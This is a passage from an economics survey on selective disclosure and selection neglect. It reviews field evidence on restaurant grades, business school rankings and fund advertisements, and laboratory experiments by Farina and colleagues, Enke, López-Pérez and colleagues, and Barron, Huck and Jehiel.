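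Cost is a weak explanation for the missing labels, because Mathios describes a market in which firms could disclose credibly and cheaply. Product differentiation is a possible explanation. Some people like a rich dressing, so fat is not simply a sign of low quality, and the maker of one may have seen little point in competing with low-fat brands on fat. Inattention is also possible. The drop in sales suggests that some shoppers read the new labels, but they may never have noticed when a label was missing.

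### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene. The share of restaurants receiving an A rose from 58 percent when the program began to 83 percent by 2003, according to the website Transparency Policy.

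After the change, posting the card was compulsory in some places and voluntary in others, so comparing them offered a test of unraveling. If diners ignored a missing card, a dirty restaurant could hide its card, and voluntary posting would give it little reason to clean up. Hygiene improved nearly as much under voluntary posting as under compulsory posting. This may be because diners were skeptical of restaurants that posted no card, but restaurants may instead have expected posting to become compulsory and cleaned their kitchens in advance.

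Jin and Leslie also reported that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this finding does not hold with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness did fall relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. It is therefore uncertain whether the cards improved health.

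Where posting grades is voluntary, most restaurants do not post them. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grades in 2011, and its inspectors ask the manager whether the restaurant would like one. Good restaurants as well as bad ones declined. *Incomplete Disclosure* attributes this largely to countersignaling, in which a sender with a good reputation stays silent to show that it needs no certificate. The better A restaurants stayed silent, while weaker As and stronger Bs disclosed their grades to stand out from the rest. A diner who assumed the worst about every ungraded restaurant would therefore have been wrong about some of the cleanest ones.

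Customers can also overlook grades that are posted. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores for restaurants in San Francisco, purchase intentions for low scorers fell by 12 percent relative to higher scorers. Yelp later added an alert to the pages of low-scoring restaurants, which made a poor score harder to miss, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9 percent. If people overlook posted scores, they probably overlook missing ones too, and a researcher who sees only their choices could mistake this inattention for naivety.

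### Business schools and their rankings

Countersignaling is even clearer among business schools. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) recorded which rankings 240 American MBA programs displayed on the main pages of their websites in spring 2012. The table groups schools by their overall rank in *U.S. News & World Report*. Its last two columns cover the Princeton Review's list of top business schools and accreditation by AACSB, neither of which ranks schools. Almost every school in the sample had AACSB accreditation.

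| *U.S. News* rank | Displays any ranking | Mentions Princeton Review list | Mentions AACSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 9% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 30% | 78% |

In the unraveling argument, the best senders have the most to gain from disclosure, but the top business schools disclosed least. Luca and Smith think these schools can stay quiet because applicants already know they are good. Business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were less likely to display a ranking, which supports this explanation. Cost can't be the reason, because adding a line to a website is nearly free.

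Lower-ranked schools chose which rankings to mention. Luca and Smith counted 38 rankings from six publishers, which gave a mid-ranked school many chances to find one that flattered it. Of the schools that mentioned a ranking, 72 percent also left out or blurred some detail. For example, they wrote "top 20" when they were exactly 20th, or dropped the words "in the Northeast" from a regional honor.

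None of this establishes that applicants were fooled, because Luca and Smith had no data on what applicants inferred, and anyone could look up the rankings that a school left off its website. Moos (2026), in *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, studied prospective students using the scores they submit from the GMAT, an admissions test. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), these students did not treat a school's absence from a ranking as bad news. This looks like what happens in laboratory experiments, where people fail to draw conclusions from silence, but a school can be absent without having chosen to be, and applicants may have other information about it.

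### Mutual funds that advertise their winners

Mutual fund companies choose what to disclose in the same way as middling business schools. Taha (2021) notes that their advertisements regularly show the past returns of only some of their funds. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. Companies need no skill to achieve this, because if funds do well or badly purely by chance, the best of a company's four funds will on average reach the 80th percentile, and the best of ten the 91st.

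Investors should therefore discount the advertised returns, and Koehler and Mercer tested whether they do in two experiments. In the first, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the returns as representative unless the advertisement made clear that the company had selected them. The second used advertisements from a large, well-known company. A simple cue about the larger set of funds the company had chosen from corrected the error, although people's skill in statistical reasoning also mattered.

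Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand how selection works and what selected data are worth, but do not think of the unseen funds until something reminds them. Perhaps the cue worked better than the statistics did in the secret-number game because fund investors had an easier task. They only had to remember that other funds existed and trust the advertised returns less.

The experiments rule out rival explanations better than the field cases do. A company may leave out funds because advertising space is expensive, but a careful investor should discount the returns whatever the motive. Real differences between funds cannot explain the results either, because the experimenters controlled what people saw. The remaining explanation is inattention, in the specific form that Koehler and Mercer propose.

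Investors may also overrate advertised funds because they expect winning streaks to continue. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports evidence for this from seven experiments on the disclosure that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires in fund advertisements. The disclosure did not work because people understood it but still believed that past trends would persist. That belief alone would not explain why Koehler and Mercer's cue helped, since a reminder that the company runs other funds gives someone who trusts a streak no reason to change their mind.

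## Picking the best three of fifty: an experiment on selected evidence

Like Milgrom's salesman, a mutual fund company that advertises only the best of its ten funds chooses which evidence to show. It has N = 10 pieces of evidence and shows K = 1. Investors rarely know N when they see such an advertisement. In a laboratory game, Farina and colleagues set both numbers and told them to everyone, so they could measure how beliefs changed as senders had more evidence to choose from.

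### Two urns and four letters

In each round a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, in different proportions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the color of the urn and N balls drawn from it at random with replacement. The sender could show the receiver up to K of these balls but could not change the letters on them. The receiver then guessed the percentage chance that the urn was red. Senders earned one point for every percentage point of that guess, whatever the true color, so they always wanted receivers to think the urn was red. Receivers won either 100 points or nothing, and their chance of winning depended on the accuracy of their guess, under a rule that gave them a reason to state their true belief.

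The participants were 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each took part in one of six treatments, in which K was 1 or 3 and N was K, 10 or 50. They played 30 rounds in the same role, with a new, randomly chosen partner in each. After every round both players saw the color of the urn, all N balls, the message, the guess and the payoffs, so receivers learned what the sender had left out. Farina and colleagues analyzed the last 15 rounds, after participants had had time to learn.

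When N equals K, a sender can hide balls but has no others to replace them with, so each hidden ball leaves a visible gap. When N is 10 or 50, the sender can choose which balls to show and still fill every place.

### What three As are worth

In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues tested, as in Milgrom's analysis of the salesman, senders show their K best balls, whatever the color of the urn, and receivers expect this. Receivers therefore treat an empty place as a D, so a sender can show or hide a D without changing the guess. Replacing an A with a B, or leaving a place empty instead of showing a ball better than a D, lowers the guess.

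Suppose a receiver sees three As. If the sender had only three balls, the probability of this message would be 0.45³, or about 9.1 percent, with a red urn and 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, with a yellow one. Since the two colors are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of red as 9.1 / (9.1 + 0.1), or about 99 percent.

Now suppose the sender picked the best three of 50. A sender with a red urn can almost always find three As. A sender with a yellow urn fails only if the 50 balls include no A (0.5 percent of the time), one A (2.9 percent) or two (7.8 percent). That leaves an 89 percent chance of having three As to show. The message looks nearly conclusive, but it raises the probability of red only from 50 percent to 1 / (1 + 0.89), or about 53 percent.

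The same method gives the right beliefs for other values of N, if senders always show their best three:

| N | Red-urn senders with three As | Yellow-urn senders with three As | Probability of red after three As | Probability of red after two As and a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 93% | 31% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 89% | 53% | almost 0% |

Having more evidence to choose from can make senders more informative. With ten balls, most red-urn senders can show three As and most yellow-urn senders cannot, so sophisticated receivers learn more than they would from three random balls. Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects. As N grows, yellow-urn senders can imitate red-urn senders more often, but those who still cannot are easier to identify. When N is 50, a sender who shows two As and a B almost certainly has the yellow urn. The first effect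 eventually outweighs the second, because with enough balls everyone can show three As.

Even sophisticated receivers therefore remain partly uncertain, unlike in the secret-number game, where a sender could prove the number. Because red-urn senders cannot prove that their urn is red, stranger equilibria are also possible. For example, if receivers took any ball as a sign of yellow, no sender would show one, and receivers would never find out that they were wrong. Farina and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that better letters lead to higher guesses, which held for 90 percent of the message pairs they could compare in the data.

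### From concealing to selecting

Farina and colleagues graded each message by counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or an empty place as 1, and taking the average. A sender who showed K balls at random would average 2.50.

| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places filled, K = 1 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Places filled, K = 3 | 63% | 95% | 97% |
| Average grade, K = 1 | 2.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
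| Predicted grade, K = 1 | 2.57 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Average grade, K = 3 | 2.27 | 3.24 | 3.54 |
| Predicted grade, K = 3 | 2.52 | 3.52 | 3.98 |

When senders could not select, they left about a third of the places empty. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they left almost none empty, because they nearly always had something good to show. A researcher who looked only for missing evidence would have concluded that these senders were open, although their messages were less representative than when they could not select.

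Most senders selected much as the theory predicts. In the last 15 rounds, 24 percent followed the equilibrium strategy every time, and 56 percent did so at least 80 percent of the time. The grades still fell short of the predictions in every treatment. In *Selective disclosure*, an earlier study that Farina and colleagues merged into their paper, Ispano also found that senders selected imperfectly and withheld some favorable evidence. The merged paper includes a second experiment with only two kinds of ball and more than two possible states. Its results were similar where the designs could be compared.

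### Senders who avoid misleading people

Some senders systematically showed lower grades than predicted. Farina and colleagues measured how far each sender's messages fell below the best available ones, separately for red and yellow urns, and used an algorithm to sort senders into three groups. The largest group stayed close to the equilibrium. A smaller group showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they passed over their As and often showed their worst balls. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They seemed reluctant to let true evidence create a false belief. An aversion to lying cannot explain their behavior, because everything they could show was true.

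With K at 3, these senders made up 9 percent of the total when N was 10 and 17 percent when it was 50. Their candor cost them money. With N at 50, they averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders near the equilibrium, a difference of about 17 cents. With N at 10, the averages were 32 and 60.

The percentages represent only three senders in one treatment and six in the other, so the estimates of the group's size and earnings are imprecise. But the same pattern appeared in all six treatments and held under several other ways of grouping senders, so the finding is more secure than these small counts alone would make it. The motive is less certain, because a sender who wanted the receiver to earn more would make the same choices as one who disliked deceiving people.

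Candid senders made messages more informative than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues measured informativeness as the correlation between the urn's color and the guess of an ideal receiver who knew how senders in the treatment behaved. With K at 3 and N at 50, the correlation was 0.39, while the theory predicted 0.22. Most earlier disclosure experiments could not have found senders communicating more than predicted, because the theory predicted that they would reveal everything.

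### How far receivers discounted

When the sender had only one ball, receivers who saw an A guessed 82 percent on average, which is what an A drawn at random implies. When the sender had 50 balls, the average guess after an A fell to 64 percent. Receivers evidently understood that an A selected by the sender is weaker evidence than one drawn at random.

They still did not discount enough. Almost every sender with a yellow urn can find one A among 50 balls, so if all senders showed their best ball, an A would leave the probability of red at 50 percent. Because some senders were candid, an A raised it slightly above that. The best guesses in the table account for how senders actually behaved, and are fitted values from a regression by Farina and colleagues on the two treatments with 50 balls. The average guess after three As is also a fitted value.

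| Message, with N = 50 | Face value | Average guess | Best guess | Best guess if all senders showed their best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A (K = 1) | 82% | 64% | 55% | 50% |
| Three As (K = 3) | 99% | 67% | 57% | 53% |

Receivers also discounted messages other than As. Farina and colleagues compared guesses about messages with the same average grade when senders could and could not select. With K at 1, selection lowered guesses by 19 points when N was 10 and by 17 points when N was 50, but it should have lowered them by 29 and 26 points. With K at 3, it lowered them by 25 and 28 points, when it should have lowered them by 31 and 43. Receivers made four fifths of the necessary correction when they saw three balls out of ten, and about two thirds in the other treatments.

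Cao and Sun (2026, *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*) model receivers as ignoring selection completely, but they acknowledge that this experiment and the secret-number game support only the weaker claim that receivers are not skeptical enough. People also make mistakes about selected evidence when nobody is trying to persuade them (Enke 2020, *What You See Is All There Is*), so misjudging the sender's motives need not be the whole cause.

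### Silence compared with selection

The same game allows both concealment and selection, so Farina and colleagues could compare the errors each produces. The table gives response gaps in percentage points.

| K | N | All messages | Every place filled | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | – |
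| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | – |

Receivers overrated silent senders by about 10 points with one ball and 15 with three. They overrated senders who filled every place with selected balls by between 5 and 12 points. The only statistically significant difference between silence and selection was between silence with three balls and selection of three from ten. Receivers were most accurate when senders had no balls other than the ones on view.

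Selection still distorted beliefs more overall, because receivers faced it in nearly every round once N exceeded K. With one ball, they saw silence only a third of the time. With three, only 39 of 540 messages were completely silent, and most senders who held something back still showed one or two balls. Judging from the averages in the table, the gap for those partly concealed messages was about 8 points.

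Selection explains only part of the receivers' optimism. When the sender had only one ball and so could not select, receivers who saw it still guessed 5 points too high. Selection from 10 or 50 balls therefore added only about 5 to 7 points to that error. The comparison is cleaner when K is 3, because receivers who saw all three balls guessed slightly too low, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

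### Why the average error is smaller than full neglect would produce

Guesses were 12 points too high on average. They would have been about 49 points too high if every sender had shown the best three of 50 balls and every receiver had taken them at face value.

Most of the difference comes from receivers' discounting. If the naive guess takes the grades at face value, the average guess with N at 50 corresponds to a naivety weight *w* of about 0.32 after one A and 0.25 after three. These weights lie between those for the secret-number game without feedback (0.40) and with it (0.16). Candid senders account for some of the rest. They raised the right answer after three As from 53 to 57 percent, and because of them receivers often saw messages less flattering than three As.

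The conditions also favored accuracy. Receivers knew N, knew what the sender wanted and had seen what senders left out in 15 earlier rounds. In many treatments receivers grew more skeptical during the session, so people who see such messages for the first time may be less skeptical.

A modest average error can also hide large individual errors. Farina and colleagues show that a simple model with naive and sophisticated receivers reproduces the pattern of gaps across treatments. An average guess of 67 percent after three As would result if a quarter of receivers guessed 99 percent and the rest guessed 57. The naive quarter would then be wrong by more than 40 points. The same average could also result if all receivers adjusted slightly too little for selection. In a 2024 version of the paper, Farina and colleagues wrote that some receivers "partially neglect" selection, which lies between these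 two possibilities.

How much a naive receiver loses also depends on how many pieces of evidence the sender can choose from. In an earlier, simpler experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), a researcher wants an evaluator to approve a treatment that works at each of two sites with probability one half. The researcher secretly learns the result at one site, then chooses where to run the official trial. The best strategy is to use the known site if the treatment works there and the other site if it doesn't. The evaluator sees a success three quarters of the time. After a success, the treatment works at two thirds of the sites on average, while a naive evaluator would estimate three quarters, so with only two sites, complete neglect raises the estimate by only about 8 percentage points.

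Researchers in that experiment mostly chose sites as predicted, but evaluators departed significantly from the theory. In theory, being able to choose should sometimes hurt a researcher who faces sophisticated evaluators. For example, an evaluator who was already inclined to approve should refuse after a failure, because when the researcher can choose, a failure means that the treatment failed at both sites. In the experiment, researchers always gained from being able to choose.

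### How much information got through

The response gap measures optimism, but receivers can also fail to tell a good message from a bad one. To measure this, Farina and colleagues calculated the correlation between the urn's color and receivers' guesses. The difference between this correlation and an ideal receiver's shows how much information receivers failed to use.

| K | N | Predicted | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers |
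|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With K at 3, the correlation between the color of the urn and actual receivers' guesses fell from 0.59 to 0.15 as N went from 3 to 50. The color therefore accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in guesses with three balls and 2 percent with 50 (the squares of the correlations). Most of the fall comes from senders, since even an ideal receiver's correlation would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.39. But actual receivers also fell further short of the ideal, since their correlation was four fifths of the ideal receiver's with three balls and less than half of it with 50.

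Senders became more informative when the number of balls increased from 3 to 10, which should have made receivers better informed. But the correlation for actual receivers rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, and the change was not significant. Receivers gained little from the extra information because using it requires them to notice what a B beside two As implies about the other seven balls.

### Forcing senders to show more

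Governments often respond to concealment by requiring disclosure. In this game, the equivalent rule would require senders to show exactly K balls. With 10 or 50 balls, senders already filled at least 95 percent of the places, so the rule would change almost nothing. A sender with a yellow urn could still comply by showing three As.

Compulsory disclosure did little even when N equaled K. Farina and colleagues simulated the one-ball treatment using the observed behavior of each group of senders, which gave a correlation of 0.32 between color and guess. When every sender was forced to show the ball, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted each letter as before. It rose to 0.34 if receivers interpreted the letters correctly on average, because they no longer had to think about the sender's motives.

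The rule does so little because it also stops candid senders from using a blank to tell the truth, as they sometimes do. A candid sender who holds an A from a yellow urn may prefer to show nothing, and the rule would force them to show the misleading A. But the correlation doesn't capture uniform errors, and would stay the same if all receivers guessed 10 points too high. Receivers overrated silent senders by more than they overrated a disclosed ball, so ending silence might reduce their optimism even where it barely changes the correlation.

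Raising K addresses selection more directly. For a given N, receivers who reason correctly always learn at least as much when senders can show more. With ten balls, showing three instead of one raised the correlation for actual receivers from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that showing more helped. Three balls are still very few out of 50. If senders always showed their best balls, seeing five As out of 50 would make red 64 percent likely, and seeing ten would make it 98 percent likely, because few yellow urns yield that many.

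Raising K has practical limits because receivers may not have time to take in more evidence. Farina and colleagues mention nutrition labels as a way to compress many facts into a few figures, though compression loses information and someone must check the figures. A regulator could also reduce N by specifying what the sender must report, as when a recruiter asks for particular parts of an applicant's work history. That can backfire, because a sophisticated receiver learns less from three balls out of three than from the best three out of ten.

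### Receivers who know how much the sender holds

Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls had been drawn (N), so wrong beliefs about N could not explain their errors. Receivers knew they were seeing the best three of 50 balls and still guessed too high, so forgetting about unseen evidence cannot fully explain the mistake. In Koehler and Mercer's mutual fund experiments, reminding people about selection was enough to correct their judgments, but receivers in the urn game must also judge how likely 50 balls from a yellow urn are to include three As.

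Outside the laboratory, receivers usually have to guess N as well, and theory suggests that this uncertainty gives senders more freedom to mislead even sophisticated receivers. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models a sender who can show as much of their data as they like. If the receiver knows how much data the sender has, any missing data is obvious and attempts to mislead fail. If the receiver doesn't know, a sender with a large dataset can drop unfavorable observations and pass for a sender with less data but stronger evidence. The more uncertain the receiver is, the more senders can do this. Those harmed include honest senders with little data, because receivers suspect them of having dropped observations.

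Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reach a related result in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* for senders who run one public experiment and can then run more in private, like drug companies that run further trials after approval. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments the sender can run, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running that many uninformative ones and disclosing them all. The possibility of hidden experiments damages the sender's credibility only if the receiver is unsure of the limit. In both models, knowing how much evidence the sender could have protects receivers better than it does in the urn game, because the sender can disclose all of it.

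A wrong belief about N, the number of balls the sender chose from, can mislead a receiver more than the errors that Farina and colleagues measured. If a sender shows three As chosen from 50 balls, a receiver who reasons perfectly but believes the sender had only ten will be 93 percent sure that the urn is red. The right answer is 53 percent if senders always show their best balls.

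## Selected samples without a persuader: a news program and other people's investments

In the urn game, receivers had to allow for a sender who wanted them to guess red. *What You See Is All There Is*, by the economist Benjamin Enke, reports an experiment at the University of Bonn that had no such sender. A computer program chose the evidence by a fixed rule that every participant knew, and nobody gained from a wrong answer.

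### A program that agrees with its audience

In each task the computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. Nearly all guessed the side their draw was on. The program then showed them every remaining draw on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added randomly chosen draws from the other side to make three. Enke had in mind news sources and social networks that leave out stories their audience would disagree with.

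Suppose the first draw is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the program shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible draws average 130. But the program would have shown any other high draw, so the two hidden ones must each be 50, 70 or 90. These average 70, and the best estimate is therefore

(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group saw the same draws as the selection group, plus the number 70 for each hidden low draw or 130 for each hidden high one. Both groups had the same information, but the control group only needed to average six numbers. In one of the eight tasks, the draws differed from this example, but the correct answer was again 110 and the average of the visible draws was again 130. The control group's estimates averaged 109.8, and the selection group's averaged 119.4. The control group came close to the correct answer in every task, while the selection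 group always leaned toward the average of the visible draws. This error lowered the selection group's expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

This kind of selection can also make people disagree. Suppose both hidden draws in the example are 70, and a second participant sees one of them first. That person guesses "below", and the program shows the other 70 and two of the four high draws. If both participants average what they see, the first will say 130 and the second about 100, although the six draws are the same and both should say about 110. Unlike a salesman who picks flattering facts, who pushes all naive customers in the same direction, the program can push naive participants in different directions depending on their first impressions.

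### Two kinds of answer

An average of 119 is about halfway between the right answer and complete neglect, but few people consistently made half the correction. Enke estimated a naivety weight for each person, like the *w* of earlier sections, where 0 means correcting exactly and 1 means averaging only the visible draws. Across three versions of the experiment, 60 percent of the 224 participants had a typical weight of 0 or 1. Among those with a stable pattern of answers, 87 percent did.

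These results make it more likely that the receivers in the urn game were also a mixture of naive and sophisticated people, rather than a group in which everyone corrected slightly too little.

However, the percentages make the split look cleaner than it was. People counted as stable if at least three of their eight answers fitted the same weight, and only 53 percent met this low standard. The rest had an average weight of about 0.35, so they also neglected the hidden draws, but how much they did so varied from task to task. Most people also rounded to multiples of 5 or 10, which could move an estimate onto one of the two benchmark answers.

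People who neglected the hidden draws put in almost as much effort as the others. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each task, and slower answers were only slightly more accurate. If taking longer caused the improvement, someone who ignored the hidden draws completely would need about four more minutes per task to correct for them exactly. Most participants also knew how to work out the missing 70. When Enke asked them what ten draws would average if all were below 100, or all above it, almost 80 percent answered correctly.

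### Whether the missing draws come to mind

People who can calculate the correction may fail to make it because they never think of the hidden draws, or because they think of them but find it too hard to work out what the program's rule implies. Enke ran three further tests to distinguish between these explanations.

In one test, the true value was the average of eight draws, and participants saw four of them, chosen at random. The expected average of the hidden draws was 100, so if the visible ones averaged 130, the best estimate was 115. Participants no longer had to reason about a selection rule, but the proportions who gave the right answer and who averaged only the visible draws were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main experiment.

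This result also rules out a milder mistake as the main cause. People in the main experiment might have remembered the hidden draws but counted each as 100, which would give 120 in the worked example. Anyone who reasoned that way would have been right when the hidden draws were random. But the test doesn't rule out that people thought of the hidden draws and assumed they resembled the visible ones.

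In another test, Enke made the arithmetic harder without changing what participants had to infer about the hidden draws. In both a simple and a complex version, every low draw was 70, so anyone who started with a high draw knew that each missing number was 70. The high draws were all 130 in the simple version, but in the complex version they were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. A participant might see 130 four times in the simple version, or 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one. The average naivety weight was 0.13 in the simple version and between 0.2 and 0.3 higher in the complex one. Neglect fell when Enke kept the complex version's numbers but reduced the draws from six to two.

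Enke's explanation is that arithmetic takes up attention people could otherwise use to ask what is missing. Awkward numbers seem unlikely to make more people assume that hidden draws resemble visible ones. But they do make the final sum harder, so a few people may have remembered the missing 70s and left them out to save effort.

In the most direct test, Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to pay attention to the draws that the program did not show. The hint contained no new information, but the median weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. Enke puts the overall reduction at about half. The people who improved must have been able to make the correction already, like the investors in Koehler and Mercer's experiments. The hint did not help everyone, so some people probably had trouble with the logic as well.

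In an earlier series of experiments, where the true value depended on 15 draws, Enke also found selection neglect, a split between two types of people, and effects of both complexity and a reminder. In one version, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had received the same evidence. They seldom did, even when the others disagreed with them.

### Knowing that something is missing, but not what

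Participants in Bonn knew the program's selection rule, so they had something to calculate when reminded. Newspaper readers may know that a paper leaves things out without knowing what. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment that varied how much 186 students at the University of Valencia knew about the selection rule.

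Each student had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, and the number of red balls was equally likely to be 10, 40 or 60. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls from the urn and put them back. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but showed each blue one with a probability of 10 percent. The student then guessed how many red balls were in the urn and stated how confident they were. A correct guess in one randomly chosen round paid €10.

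The rule made every urn look redder than it was. Over many draws, about 53 percent of the visible balls would be red if the urn held 10 red balls, 87 percent if it held 40, and 94 percent if it held 60. Anyone who treated the visible balls as a random sample would usually guess 60.

| What students knew | Guesses of 60 | Average guess in last round | Students who won the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 36.6 | 55% |
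| Only that some draws were hidden | 53% | 51.0 | 47% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% | 49.8 | 39% |

Since the three urns were equally likely, about a third of the guesses should have been 60, and the average urn held 36.7 red balls. Students who knew the exact rule showed no sign of neglect on average. Their task was easier than the one in Bonn, because the computer hid only blue balls. A student who saw only two red balls could conclude that the other three of the five draws were blue.

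Students who knew only that some draws were hidden did about as badly as students who didn't know any were hidden. This limits what we can conclude from Enke's reminder, which worked on people who could count each missing draw as 70, because the students in Valencia didn't know which color was more likely to be hidden. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that people in this position often notice the problem but ignore it, because treating the sample as random makes the task manageable. If so, people can neglect selection even when they think of the unseen evidence.

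A student who didn't know the rule, and had no reason to think that the computer favored either color, might reasonably start by assuming that it favored neither. But the evidence soon counted against that assumption, because the students knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red, and most kept seeing samples that were much redder. Even so, average confidence in their guesses rose over the ten rounds, and those who didn't know the rule were about as confident as those who did.

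Training in statistics made no difference to these errors. Students who did better on a test of reflective thinking tended to take the sample at face value more consistently, which made them more likely to overestimate the red balls when they didn't know the rule. Each version of the experiment had a single session of 62 students, so small differences between versions mean little, but the gap between 31 percent and 53 percent is too large to dismiss for that reason.

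### Learning from businesses that other people opened

Evidence can also be selected without any person or program choosing what to show. Someone who wants to start a business can study existing businesses but not the ones other people considered and rejected. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) shows how this can make investors too optimistic, and why the error can last even when everyone has a long record to learn from.

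In his main example, with numbers added, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and return 10, the other half are poor and return 0, and opening one costs 6. Each investor forms an impression of a business before deciding whether to open it. A lucrative business looks good half the time and middling half the time, while a poor one looks bad half the time and middling half the time. A business that looks middling is therefore equally likely to be lucrative or poor. It returns 5 on average, so it is not worth opening.

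Now suppose a newcomer doesn't know these odds and consults the record of existing businesses. The newcomer forms an impression of each one and checks how those that look middling turned out. If the earlier investors reasoned correctly, they opened only businesses that looked good to them, all of which were lucrative. Impressions differ from person to person, so half of these businesses look middling to the newcomer. Because all of that half succeeded, the newcomer opens a new business that looks middling, at an expected loss of 1.

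Such mistakes add failures to the record, but not enough to correct the error. If everybody opens middling businesses, the record will contain all the lucrative businesses and half of the poor ones. Of the businesses on record that look middling to a newcomer, two thirds are lucrative, and their average return is 6.67. That is more than the cost of 6, so people keep opening middling businesses, which really return 5 on average. If the cost were 7, investors would settle at opening three quarters of the middling businesses, because the middling ones on record would then return exactly 7 on average.

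More generally, a rational investor compares the cost with E[*x* | *a*], the expected return *x* given the investor's own impression *a*. A naive investor unknowingly compares it with E[*x* | *a*, *b* ≥ *a*\*], where *b* is an earlier investor's impression and *a*\* is the weakest impression on which people invest. The extra condition raises the expected return if better impressions are more typical of better projects. Otherwise, Jehiel shows that the same habit can lead to too little investment.

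The theory predicts that rational investors make things worse for naive ones, because they open fewer bad businesses and so leave a record with fewer failures. It also predicts that the error disappears if everyone forms the same impression of a given business. Any business that looks middling to the newcomer then also looked middling to the person who opened it, so the record of middling businesses is a fair sample.

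### Testing the theory with dice

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) tested these predictions in the laboratory. According to the 2023 working paper, 192 people in Berlin took part. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a successful project paid €3.40, so it was worth investing if the chance of success was above 29 percent.

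An investor saw only one of the three dice. The chance of success was 15 percent if that die showed a 6, 28 percent if it showed an 8 and 36 percent if it showed a 9. A rational investor who cared only about average earnings would therefore invest only when the die showed a 9 or a 10, which would be the case for a fifth of all projects.

Participants worked in groups of three. Each saw the results of projects that the other two had funded, sorted by the value of the die that the participant observed. The other two had based their decisions on different dice. If the other two invested whenever their own die showed at least 6, then 30 percent of the recorded projects with a 6 on the participant's die would succeed, twice the true rate. A naive investor would therefore invest in any project with a 6 or higher, which is half of all projects.

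Barron and colleagues varied the record that participants saw. The last column gives the share of possible die values on which people invested during the final five of 20 rounds.

| Past projects in the record | Rational prediction | Naive prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, funded or not | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Funded projects only | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Funded projects only, with a computer in the group that funded only successes | 20% | 58% | 42% |
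| Funded projects only, with everyone seeing the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Every difference went in the direction Jehiel's theory predicts for naive investors. People invested more when they saw only funded projects, more still when one group member was a computer that never made a mistake, and no more than usual when all three members looked at the same die. A liking for investment cannot explain this pattern, although it may explain why people invested too often even when the record was complete.

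Hiding the unfunded projects raised investment by 8 percentage points, much less than the 30 the theory predicts if everybody is naive. Participants knew how the dice worked, so they could have ignored the record and calculated the odds. Some probably tried, because people in another group who didn't know how the dice determined success invested even more.

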